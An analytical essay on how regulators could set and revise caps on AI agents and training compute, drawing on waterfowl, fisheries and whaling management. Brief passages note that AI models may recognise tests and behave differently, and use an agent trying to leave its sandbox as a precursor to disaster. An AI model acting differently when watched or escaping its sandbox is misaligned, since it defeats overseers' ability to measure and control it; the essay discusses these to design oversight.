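Since the 2017 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has chosen each season's package of hunting rules in the autumn of the year before, so the spring count behind it is now more than a year old when hunting begins. The agency recalculated the whole policy for this longer delay and reported that its simulations suggested results would not get much worse. It could do this because its models predicted a year ahead with known errors.

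In 2020 and 2021, the pandemic prevented most of the surveys. The agency did not update the model weights and used predicted populations instead of counts. It estimated the 2021 mallard population at 8.62 million with a standard error of 1.43 million, or 17% of the estimate, compared with about 4% for the 2024 count. The agency kept the liberal package in place. The objective was long-run average harvest, so greater uncertainty did not automatically require a stricter limit.

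The agency has also been changing how it issues the limits. It used to write new federal regulations every year, which took at least four published documents. Since 2018, the final rule had appeared on average only seven days before the season, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026). The agency announced a simpler process in June 2026 and was finalising it in August, according to its *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026). Under it, a memorandum sets the conditions for three years, but scientists still assess the harvest every year, and the agency can change the memorandum early if their results require it.

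### The uncertainty buffer in US fisheries

US fisheries law requires catch limits that prevent overfishing. Scientists estimate an overfishing limit for each stock, the catch above which fishing would be too heavy to sustain, but the estimate may be too high. A regional council can therefore set the permitted catch lower with this formula:

permitted catch = estimated overfishing limit × exp(z × σ)

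Sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the estimate's logarithm, measures how uncertain the estimate is. The council chooses the accepted risk, which is the probability that the permitted catch exceeds the true limit, and z is the corresponding point on the normal curve. For an accepted risk of 20%, z is −0.84. The table shows the permitted catch as a share of the estimated limit.

| Accepted risk | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
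|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 94% | 88% | 78% |
| 40% | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| 20% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 8% |

The formula separates a scientific question from a political one. Scientists estimate σ, and the council decides how much risk to accept, up to 50% under federal guidelines. The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which covers the West Coast, has often accepted a risk of 45%, so for a well-studied stock with a σ of 0.5, it takes only 6% off the estimate. But it uses a larger σ for stocks that scientists know less about, and raises σ as an assessment gets older.

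An AI regulator could use the same formula. In the invented case of the developer with 10,000 agents, the regulator estimated that 15,000 would be tolerable and set the cap at 12,000. Because so few incidents were detected and the detection rate is uncertain, σ is about 0.5, so the 12,000 cap has roughly a one in three chance of being too high. If the regulator accepted a 20% risk, the cap would be about 9,800, slightly below the 10,000 agents the developer was already running.

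Choosing σ is the hard part. Fisheries scientists can compare successive assessments of the same stock to see how much the estimates change, but AI has no such record. The formula also assumes that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. If the estimate is regularly twice the true value and σ is 0.5, a council that thinks it is accepting a 20% risk is accepting a 71% risk.

### The whaling commission's catch limit algorithm

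The International Whaling Commission (IWC) suspended commercial whaling in the mid-1980s, and its scientists then designed a safer way to set limits. Their catch limit algorithm needs only past catches and surveys of whale numbers. The IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) refers to the finished procedure, standards for the data, and full documentation of the computer program.

The algorithm fits a simple population model to the catches and surveys. Many combinations of population size, growth rate and survey bias are compatible with the data, so it gives each a weight according to how well it fits. For each combination, it then calculates a limit:

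limit = 0, if D is 0.54 or less

limit = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P, if D is above 0.54

P is the current population, D is that population as a share of its size before whaling, and μ measures how fast it can grow. The limit is zero when D is below 54%, the protection level. Suppose there are 20,000 whales, at 74% of their original number, and μ is 2%. The limit would be 240 whales. If the same 20,000 were only 60% of the original number, the limit would be 72.

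The algorithm then ranks the limits from all the combinations and takes the one at about the 41st percentile, slightly below the middle. This makes the rule stricter when the evidence is poor. The limit can be above zero when 30% of the weight is on combinations in which the population is below the protection level. If a less precise survey raises that share to 45%, the limit is zero, even if the best estimate of the population is unchanged.

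The whaling limit also falls after eight years without a new survey, by a fifth of its original value each year until it reaches zero. This phase-out gives whalers who want to keep their limit a reason to support surveys. By contrast, the duck managers carried on with predicted numbers when they lost their surveys, and Amodei's proposed waiting period for new AI models would end even without new evidence.

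This is probably the easiest part to adapt to AI because it doesn't require a long history of data. A regulator could, for example, cut a cap of 12,000 agents by 2,400 for each quarter that a test of the developer's monitoring is overdue. As with planted incidents, the regulator should run the test itself or choose who does.

The IWC accepted the procedure but never agreed on the inspection and enforcement rules to accompany it, and its ban on commercial whaling remains. Norway and Japan use the procedure's algorithm to set their own limits. The IWC had chosen a tuning that left the whale population at 72% of its original size after 100 years in a reference simulation. Japan's Fisheries Agency used 60%, which allows larger catches. A shared formula therefore doesn't ensure equal caution if each country can choose the settings.

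Under a 1998 IWC resolution, the calculated limit applies to all whales killed by people, including those that die in fishing nets or collisions with ships. To limit the total risk, a cap on AI agents would similarly have to include internal use.

### Testing a rule on simulated worlds

The IWC's scientists tested the algorithm on simulated whale populations before recommending it, a method fisheries scientists call management strategy evaluation. They write a computer model in which they know the true population, then generate survey results from it with realistic errors and gaps. The algorithm calculates a catch limit from those results alone, the simulated whalers take their catch, and the population changes in response. After many simulated years, the scientists check how many whales are left and how many the whalers caught.

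They repeat this many times, because chance affects each run, and then change the assumptions, for example by having the population grow more slowly than expected or by making the surveys biased. In trials for Bryde's whales in the western North Pacific, the IWC's scientists tested versions of the rule both with two separate stocks and with two stocks that mix in part of the area. A good rule works tolerably well under either assumption, so managers do not have to settle which is right before using it.

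Managers of Atlantic bluefin tuna use a rule chosen in this way. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) runs the rule every three years. It aims to raise the catch limit by no more than 20% or lower it by no more than 35% at a time (ICCAT, 2022), and it doesn't make changes of less than 50 tonnes in the western Atlantic or 1,000 tonnes in the east (ICCAT, 2023). A draft from ICCAT (2024) would bind the commission to the result of a similar rule for swordfish, unless scientists find exceptional circumstances that require something else.

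These settings would be far too slow for a compute cap. If training efficiency tripled every year, the cap would have to fall by 96% in three years to keep effective compute constant, but the tuna rule's target would allow a fall of only 35%.

A small invented case shows how to compare rules for AI. A regulator wants to keep effective compute at 10²⁶ operations, but its latest measurement of efficiency is one quarter old. At that time, efficiency was 4 times its level at the base date. It normally grows by a factor of 1.5 each quarter, about fivefold a year, so it should now be 6 times that level. The regulator considers three rules:

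- **Last reading:** divide the target by the measured efficiency of 4, which gives a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.
- **Extrapolation:** divide the target by the predicted efficiency of 6, which gives 1.67 × 10²⁵.
- **Extrapolation with a buffer:** halve the extrapolated cap, which gives 8.3 × 10²⁴.

The regulator then tests each rule in two scenarios, one with normal growth and one in which a discovery raises growth to 2.5 for that quarter, bringing efficiency to 10 times its base level.

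| Rule | Effective compute with normal growth | Effective compute after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Last reading | 150% of the target | 250% of the target |
| Extrapolation | 100% | 167% |
| Extrapolation with a buffer | 50% | 83% |

Setting the cap from the last reading lets developers exceed the target by 50% even when nothing unusual happens. With data two quarters old, the excess would be 125%. Extrapolation removes the error as long as growth is steady, but after a jump developers exceed the target by 67%. Halving the cap keeps them below the target even after such a jump, but it also halves the effective compute they are permitted in an ordinary quarter.

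Whether the buffer is worthwhile depends on how often growth jumps. If exceeding the target by a given amount is nine times as bad as falling short by the same amount, the buffer is worthwhile when jumps occur in more than about 8% of quarters, or roughly once every three years. A regulator that thinks jumps are rarer than that should extrapolate without the buffer.

After a jump, the regulator must also decide whether the faster growth will last. If it assumes growth of 2.5 for the next quarter and growth returns to 1.5, effective compute will be only 60% of the target. If it assumes 1.5 and growth stays at 2.5, developers will again exceed the target by 67%. A full evaluation would run both possibilities over many quarters, add measurement errors, and let the simulated developers hide some of their efficiency gains, but it would still cover only the scenarios its designers thought to include.

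### Northern cod

Regulators can follow a sensible rule for setting catch limits and still destroy a fishery if their estimates of the stock are biased. Canada aimed to let fishing boats take about a fifth of the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador each year. Its scientists estimated the stock partly from commercial catch rates, the amount boats caught for a given effort. As the stock shrank, the remaining fish gathered in dense groups that modern trawlers could still find, so catch rates stayed high and the scientists overestimated the stock.

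An error of this kind makes the limit wrong by the same proportion. If a regulator allows boats to take 20% of the estimated stock and the estimate is twice the actual stock, the boats will take 40% of the fish.

By 1989, the scientists had recognised much of their mistake. Their advice implied a limit of about 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's 266,000, but the government set it at 235,000 to protect jobs. In July 1992, the government had to close the fishery, which put around 30,000 people out of work. The closure was supposed to last two years, but Canada didn't reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a limit of 18,000 tonnes.

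*Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) concludes that fishery managers need independent surveys whatever method they use to analyse the data. AI regulators who rely on incidents that developers detect in their own systems face a similar risk to managers without such surveys. Planted incidents and outside investigators serve the same purpose as research surveys, but only if they also cover the places where the developer finds nothing.

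The 1989 decision was a different kind of failure, because ministers had the advice and chose a limit almost twice as high as it recommended. Bluefin tuna managers now agree on the rule before they know the result, which makes such a decision harder to defend, but governments can still change the rule.

### How seldom adaptive management is carried through

The duck programme is unusual because it has lasted. Carl Walters, a founder of adaptive management, reviewed the approach's record in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007). He counted more than 100 attempts at it, from restoring desert fish to protecting the Great Barrier Reef, and judged most of them failures because nobody carried out the planned experiments. Where managers did carry them out, the monitoring had serious problems. Walters blamed a lack of money for monitoring, officials who would not admit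 uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to organise a programme.

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found a similar gap between plans and practice. Their search identified 1,336 articles, of which 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, only 13 of which were supported by published monitoring data. These figures probably understate how common adaptive management is, because some agencies may do it without writing journal articles about it, but that does not explain why the other 41 projects appeared in journals without such data.

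Walters wants managers to treat policies as deliberate experiments, which is a higher standard than that of the duck programme, whose managers learn from whichever package they choose. The duck managers had advantages that many other projects lacked, including an established survey and a duty to make a decision every year. An AI regulator could give itself similar advantages by securing a budget for monitoring before it sets the first cap and by making each cap expire unless someone renews it.

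Even in the duck programme, disagreements about values have been harder to settle than disagreements about biology. In *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, Johnson and Williams (1999) saw unresolved value judgements as the greatest threat to the programme, because managers could not agree on how to value harvests and share them out. In *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, a review after 20 years, Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015) credit the programme with reducing long-standing conflict over the regulations, but still want managers to pay more attention to how society values ducks and how those values change. Some of the reviewers helped build the programme, so their praise deserves some caution.

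Williams and Brown (2018) argue that managers should revisit the objectives, options and models themselves, not only update the numbers within them. The duck managers have done some of this. In 2018, the Atlantic Flyway stopped basing its general duck regulations on mallards and began to use four other species. A programme for the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group Report* (2022) includes a session on whether mallards still indicate how other ducks in the middle of the continent are doing. A regulator that caps AI by one benchmark will have to check whether that benchmark is still a good indicator, probably much sooner than the duck managers did.

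### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI regulators have much less data than hunting regulators. The current mallard model uses counts of the same species from 1974 to 2024. OpenAI's published log-perplexity figures cover only a few years, and each describes a different model. A regulator might have four quarters of incident data on one company's agents before the company replaces the model that runs them. It could pool data from several models, but it would have to assume that they fail in similar ways. That assumption is least safe when a new model is much more capable.

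Evidence about AI models is also easier to manipulate than animal counts. Hunters and fishing companies may under-report their catch, but a survey crew can count the animals without relying on them. An AI developer controls much of the evidence about its own models and can hide a more efficient training method. The models may also recognise a test and behave differently. A simulation of an AI cap therefore has to include assumptions about how developers and models respond to the rule, and there is little experience on which to base them.

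Finally, these rules work by correcting mistakes after they happen. If one duck season is too generous, managers can shorten the next one, and the population usually recovers. Recovery can take decades even in a fishery, as with northern cod. An AI regulator cannot recover stolen model weights or undo a catastrophe. A few bad years may hardly affect a simulation's 100-year average, but a single irreversible accident could outweigh everything else. Analysts can separately count the runs with such an accident and reject any rule that produces too many, but the count will depend on a probability they had to assume.

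## How a limit changes behaviour and the evidence

An AI regulator can't count model failures independently of the cap, because the cap determines how many tasks the models carry out, and so how often anyone has a chance to see them fail. Survey crews, by contrast, can count ducks every spring, whatever the hunting limit was. A cap also gives developers reasons to change what they build, buy and report.

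### Dual control

A controller who does not fully understand a system has to choose actions that both steer it and reveal how it responds. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control engineer, named this problem dual control in 1960. For example, a driver who brakes lightly before an icy bend loses a little time but finds out how much grip the tyres have.

The invented developer runs 10,000 agents and has about 10 incidents a quarter, of which its monitoring catches 60%. Suppose the regulator thinks incidents are equally likely to rise in proportion to the number of agents or with the square of that number, as they might if agents cause trouble by interacting in pairs. The last column shows roughly how long the monitoring data would take to bring the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of the proportional hypothesis, if that hypothesis is true.

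| Cap | Incidents per quarter if proportional | Incidents per quarter if they rise with the square | Time to reach odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 agents | 10 | 10 | Never |
| 12,000 agents | 12 | 14.4 | About six years |
| 15,000 agents | 15 | 22.5 | Almost a year |
| 20,000 agents | 20 | 40 | One quarter |

Holding the cap at 10,000 would never show which hypothesis is right, because both predict the same number of incidents there. The cautious increase to 12,000 would take so long to show it that the developer would have replaced the model many times by then. A cap of 20,000 would show it within a quarter, but if incidents rise with the square of the cap, it would lead to 40 incidents, and the regulator tolerates only 15.

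A regulator who compares only next quarter's benefits and harms ignores what they would learn from raising the limit. Dual control counts that knowledge as a benefit. Analysts can rarely calculate the best sequence of actions exactly, because each action changes what the controller will know at every later decision. But even a rough table like this one shows when a step is too small to be informative.

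### How long a stage of a rollout should last

A developer can treat a staged rollout as an experiment, in which each stage has to run long enough to reveal any harm that would make the next stage a mistake. Suppose a model causes a certain harm at a rate p of once in 100,000 tasks. A 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once requires about 3/p tasks, or 300,000, by the same arithmetic as the upper bound for a clean record. At 10,000 tasks a day, that takes 30 days. A one-week trial would have only a 50% chance of showing the harm, and a two-week trial 75%.

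At v tasks a day, the shortest useful stage therefore lasts 3/(p × v) days. If the monitoring catches only 60% of such harms, the 30-day stage needs to last 50 days. Some harms also come to light late. If thieves usually wait three weeks before they use a stolen password, the regulator should wait three more weeks before reading the result.

Before each expansion, the regulator needs to test for the harm rate it could accept at the next stage. At 10,000 tasks a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means one harm every ten days. If the regulator will tolerate harms no more often than that at any scale, it must show that the rate is below one in 200,000 before it lets the developer double its deployment. This takes 600,000 clean tasks, or 60 days. To go straight to 80,000 tasks a day, the developer would need 240 clean days at its present volume. Three successive doublings, each with a fresh count,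 take only 180 days because the later stages run at higher volume. Counting the clean tasks from earlier stages as well would cut this to 120 days, but it would assume that the model behaves the same way at every scale, which the rollout should be testing.

A rule that stops the rollout at the first harm will often stop a good model. In the 30-day stage, a model ten times safer than required still has a 26% chance of causing at least one harm. If the regulator allows one harm instead of none, the stage has to last 47 days to give the same confidence, and the chance of wrongly stopping the safer model falls to 8%. A developer that changes its model every month never finishes a 60-day stage with a single version, so the regulator also has to decide which changes restart the stage.

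### Why probing suits only recoverable harms

A harm that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will occur three times on average in 300,000 tasks. Whatever the harm's rate, a stage must be long enough for about three occurrences on average to have a 95% chance of showing it. A developer that stops at the first occurrence causes about one on average. One occurrence does little damage if the harm is a refund to the wrong customer, but if it is the release of a dangerous pathogen, the experiment itself causes a catastrophe.

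Deliberate probing, in which the regulator raises a cap partly to see what happens, therefore suits harms that are small, quickly noticed and repairable. For catastrophic harms, the regulator has to look for more frequent events that precede them. Suppose that every disaster of a certain kind starts with an agent trying to leave its sandbox, and that one in 1,000 such attempts causes a disaster. Then 300,000 tasks without any attempt would imply a disaster rate of at most about one in 100 million tasks. But nobody has measured such a ratio, and these records would give no warning of a disaster that starts some other way.

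Testing in isolation is another substitute, but a test can also cause real harm, as happened with the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Few incidents under a tight cap

Suppose a cap allows 1,000 tasks a day, and a 90-day quarter passes without the harm it was meant to prevent. The developer argues that the cap was unnecessary because the model never causes that harm. If the developer is right, a clean quarter was certain. But if the model causes the harm once in 100,000 tasks on average, there was still a 41% chance of a clean quarter. A clean quarter is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely if the developer is right, which would move a regulator from even odds to 71% confidence in the developer's explanation. If the regulator then raised the cap to 100,000 tasks a day and the developer was wrong, the harm would occur about once a day.

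The same clean quarter at 10,000 tasks a day would be convincing, because a model with that rate would have a clean quarter only about once in 8,000. But some harms may appear only when thousands of agents work together. A clean record under a cap below that number is no evidence about whether those harms would occur, because the record would be clean either way.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg made a similar point in a 2013 Supreme Court dissent about federal supervision of state voting laws. She compared ending a safeguard that works to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Supporters of a cap can make the opposite mistake by crediting it with a clean record that a harmless model would have had anyway.

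To tell the two explanations apart, the regulator needs to compare groups that differ in their cap and in as little else as possible. One way is to stagger the rollout and choose at random which customers go first. Suppose two groups of customers each have 10 incidents per million tasks, and the developer raises the cap on agents for the first group only. The next quarter, the first group has 16 incidents per million tasks and the second has 14. Something that affected both groups, such as a new model, probably explains four of the first group's six extra incidents, which leaves two for the higher cap. With about a million tasks in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of two. The developer would need roughly fifty times as many tasks to distinguish such a difference from chance. A staggered rollout also misses any effect of total scale, such as overworked human reviewers,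 because both groups depend on the same reviewers.

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems. Testers can run as many copies of the same model as their budget allows, on the same tasks, with and without the restriction. The model may still recognise that it is being tested. Comparing a capped developer with an uncapped one is easier but gives much weaker evidence, because the two will have different models, customers and monitoring, and a company that accepts a cap may be more careful to begin with.

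### Shifts to other methods and other places

Developers can change methods quickly. American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This makes it plausible that a cap on pretraining would cause another shift, because developers already have the methods and the staff. It doesn't prove it, because no cap caused the earlier shift.

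One observed case is the Alaskan halibut fishery, where managers used to keep the catch within its limit by shortening the season. Crews responded by using more boats and gear, which were not limited, and by the early 1990s the season in the main areas had shrunk to two or three days a year.

Substitution has limits in AI as well. Caputo notes that developers get the best results from pretraining with a certain ratio of compute to data. Extra data can make up for missing compute only moderately before returns diminish. He also expects that if pretraining stops being the main route to capability, many more companies will produce frontier models. A regulator could then no longer rely on knowing the few companies that matter.

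Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, predicts that companies will split up or rebrand systems to stay outside regulatory categories, move functions to other jurisdictions and pass risks on to their customers. Harm would then decrease in the areas the regulator monitors and increase elsewhere. Paz argues from the general theory of complex systems and has no data on AI companies.

Export controls on chips, which are legally binding, show one of these responses. The United States bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, so the companies rent them abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, planning to train a model there and fly home with it. But enforcement made a difference. After the United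 States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

### Models just below a threshold

When a duty begins at a fixed number, some of those who would be slightly above it will stay slightly below. France imposes extra obligations on firms with 50 employees, and economists have found far more firms with 49 than the general pattern of firm sizes would suggest. Similarly, 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the limits in chip export rules, and used them for AI.

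It is harder to tell whether developers already do this with training runs. Epoch AI lists 2025 models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba with estimated training compute of 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, all below Europe's threshold of 10²⁵. But a shortage of chips explains this at least as well as avoidance does, since a developer could have used twice as much compute and stayed below the threshold. Clear evidence of avoidance would be a cluster of runs at about 9 × 10²⁴ and an unusual gap just above the threshold, if this pattern was absent before the law.

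A cap will always produce a cluster of models just below it, because developers comply by staying under the cap. The regulator should worry if these models are nearly as dangerous as those it wanted to prevent. Testing a random sample of them would show whether they are. The regulator can also make reporting requirements increase gradually with compute, so that a developer gains little by stopping just short of a threshold.

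### Stockpiles and the jump after a cap

A developer under a training cap can keep buying chips and collecting ideas to use when the cap ends. The cap's own indicator would not show this. Suppose that, without a cap, the largest runs would grow fivefold a year and algorithms would become three times as efficient. If a cap holds every run at the same size for a year while companies keep buying chips and doing research, the first run afterwards could use 15 times as much effective compute as the last one before the cap. Without the cap, developers would have made that increase over several models and had time to study each one.

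The jump would probably be smaller than 15-fold. Researchers can test some ideas only with large training runs, and some methods that work on small models fail on big ones. Companies also have little reason to buy chips that earn nothing, although they could rent chips out or use them to serve customers, then move them to training within days. No pause in AI development has lasted long enough to show how large the jump would be, and OpenAI's most recent one ended after 11 days.

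Stockpiling is easier to observe. Since December 2024, American rules have banned selling China the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. A limit can also cause a rush before it takes effect. Some landowners in North Carolina cut their pines early when protected woodpeckers lived nearby, because the birds' arrival would have stopped the logging. A training cap announced a year in advance gives developers the same reason to start their largest run before it takes effect.

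A regulator can make the jump in effective compute more gradual by raising the cap in steps. If it lets effective compute at most double each quarter, a 15-fold increase takes about a year. This keeps some restrictions in force after the original reason for them has gone, and developers will object. Their case is weaker if the regulator said at the start how the cap would end.

### Reports that tighten the cap

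If every reported incident makes a lower cap more likely, each report costs the developer money. Under the whaling limits of the mid-twentieth century, the Soviet Union reported killing about 2,700 humpback whales in the Southern Hemisphere. The true number was around 48,000, which became known only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Scientists who used the official figures had been counting only a small fraction of the real catch.

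No comparable case is known in AI, where no binding cap has yet depended on a company's reports. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic could have had other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets.

Planted incidents can remove much of the gain from hiding real ones. In the invented case, 6 catches and a detection rate of 60% gave an estimate of 10. If the developer hides half of what it catches, the estimate falls to 3 ÷ 0.6, or 5. But if the planted incidents go through the same reporting process and the developer cannot tell them from real ones, it will hide half of those too. The measured detection rate will then fall to 30%, and the estimate will still be 3 ÷ 0.3, or 10. The method fails if someone at the developer can recognise the planted incidents, which is a good reason to vary them and keep the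 list secret.

US aviation uses a different incentive. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and other staff, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI regulator could likewise penalise developers much more heavily for incidents they hide than for those they report. It could not ignore reported incidents altogether, because the cap has to respond to them.

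### Rivals outside the cap

A cap that applies to only some developers also affects the others, and American debate about this effect is mostly about China. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier on this index by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The second depends on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. According to ChinaTalk, the institute starts from leading American laboratories' roughly 16-fold advantage in compute, which past experience suggests should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates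 that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models.

The remaining 6.5 months are close to Epoch AI's average, but this is a weak check. A compute lead of nine months and a distillation gain of two months would fit almost as well. The institute had little evidence on distillation, mainly experiments such as DeepSeek's. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after the model was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model. ChinaTalk's author thinks the real lead is about two months longer than the index suggests, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. The author also thinks Chinese companies gain more than 6.5 months by following. Besides distilling, they can buy training tasks and data later at a lower price, copy methods that others have proven, and steal secrets.

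These figures describe the present gap and don't predict what would happen if the United States slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose separating what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the American frontier was where China is now, which is the usual figure, from how long China would take to reach today's frontier. A regulator needs the second figure, which is a forecast and much less certain.

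The answer also depends on the kind of limit. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap would stay about the same or perhaps widen. But Epoch AI dates models by their public release, so the American lead on its index could at first shrink from seven months to one, even though neither country's laboratories had changed position. Opponents of the delay could then cite the smaller lead as evidence against it, although the delay itself had caused the drop.

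A limit on compute would shorten the American lead more. If a 16-fold compute advantage amounts to 13 months and each doubling counts equally, each halving of American research compute shortens the lead by about 3.25 months. ChinaTalk argues that the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. By this arithmetic, that is true if compute is cut by half. A cut to a quarter would shorten the lead by 6.5 months, about all of the present lead, unless Chinese progress also slowed for lack of American models to copy. A cap at a fixed number of operations puts the lead at more risk than a cap on a share of compute, because the American advantage would keep shrinking as China acquired more chips.

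Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that training on a frontier model's output gives a new model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. If he is right, a six-month American pause would shorten the American lead by close to six months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives him some support. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. The article also expresses doubt that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, which supports the view that China would struggle to pull ahead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told his staff that distilling Claude could at best help them keep closing the gap and would hardly let them surpass it (AI Under Heaven, *The Imitation Trap*).

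If Chinese AI progress depends heavily on the United States, two recent restrictions should increase China's lag. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it has an interest in reporting success. The US government has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. The lag had been shrinking. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* now reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months. But the two restrictions arrived close together, so even a clear increase would not show how much was due to the limits on distillation.

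American politicians mostly hold that a slowdown would give up the country's lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, says a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge, according to Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours points out that he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with that argument. Their position is most convincing if AI soon speeds up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes permanent. ChinaTalk's estimates extrapolate from past trends, so they would not capture such a change.

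Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Global Times, predicted in September that no company would really slow down, because each wants only the others to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic have since held back some work, though only for weeks at a time, so he was not entirely right.

Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. A cap would then depend on the size of the lead, and Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that anyone will ever consider the lead large enough. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. A regulator that makes a cap depend on the lead should therefore decide in advance how many months of lead it requires, and say whether it measures the lead from a model's public release or from the end of its training.

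## Review cycles, early triggers and the legal power to change a limit

A regulator who has chosen a quantity to limit and a rule for revising the limit still has to decide how often to apply the rule. The right interval depends on how fast the technology changes and how long the regulator takes to respond. The regulator also needs legal authority to act within that interval, and the AI laws now in force provide little such authority.

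### How long a limit can stand

Suppose a regulator issues a new cap every T months, and the data behind each cap are L months old on the day it takes effect. Just before the next cap replaces it, those data are T + L months old. If the measured quantity doubles every d months, it has by then grown by a factor of

G = 2^((T + L)/d)

With a doubling time of four months, a yearly cycle with a two-month lag lets the quantity grow about 11-fold. A three-month cycle with a one-month lag lets it double. The regulator can also start from the growth it is willing to accept and work out the interval:

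T = d × log₂(G) − L

If the regulator will accept no more than a doubling, the interval between reviews can be at most d − L, where d is the doubling time and L is the lag. When the lag is as long as the doubling time, no review cycle is short enough, and the regulator has to shorten its procedure or set the cap in advance for the growth it expects.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on what is measured. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the length of tasks models complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In May, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, estimates that the compute used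 in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, doubling every five to six months. The slowest common estimate is nine months, for improvements in language-model algorithms.

| Review cycle | Lag | Growth if d = 4 months | Growth if d = 6 months | Growth if d = 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
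| 1 year | 2 months | 11 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| 2 years | 6 months | 181 times | 32 times | 10 times |

A mistake about the doubling time also matters more when review cycles are long. If the doubling time could be anywhere from three to seven months, a yearly cycle with a two-month lag allows between 4-fold and 25-fold growth, while a three-month cycle with a one-month lag allows between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold. A regulator that is unsure how fast the technology is moving therefore has a reason to review more often, even if its best estimate is that growth is slow.

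Task length is an imperfect measure of risk, however. A model that can work alone for 20 hours instead of 10 may be no more dangerous if it still lacks a necessary skill, or much more dangerous if the extra hours let it finish an attack. The formula shows how far the evidence can go out of date, but the regulator has to judge separately how much that matters.

A binding cap would also slow the growth. If a training cap lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight, the yearly cycle would allow 3.4-fold growth instead of 11-fold. But the regulator would learn how much growth had slowed only after the cap had been in force for a while, so it should begin with the short interval and lengthen it later.

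### The intervals that others have proposed

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends a review at least every year. Regulators would check the thresholds, the lists of controlled technology and the methods for detecting violations, and assess whether the controls are achieving their purpose. The model is the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, whose list the responsible agency must review at least every two years. Two years may suit a list of pathogens, but even the yearly minimum is long for AI given the doubling times above. Heim and Koessler's suggestion of a check every couple of months fits those doubling times much better.

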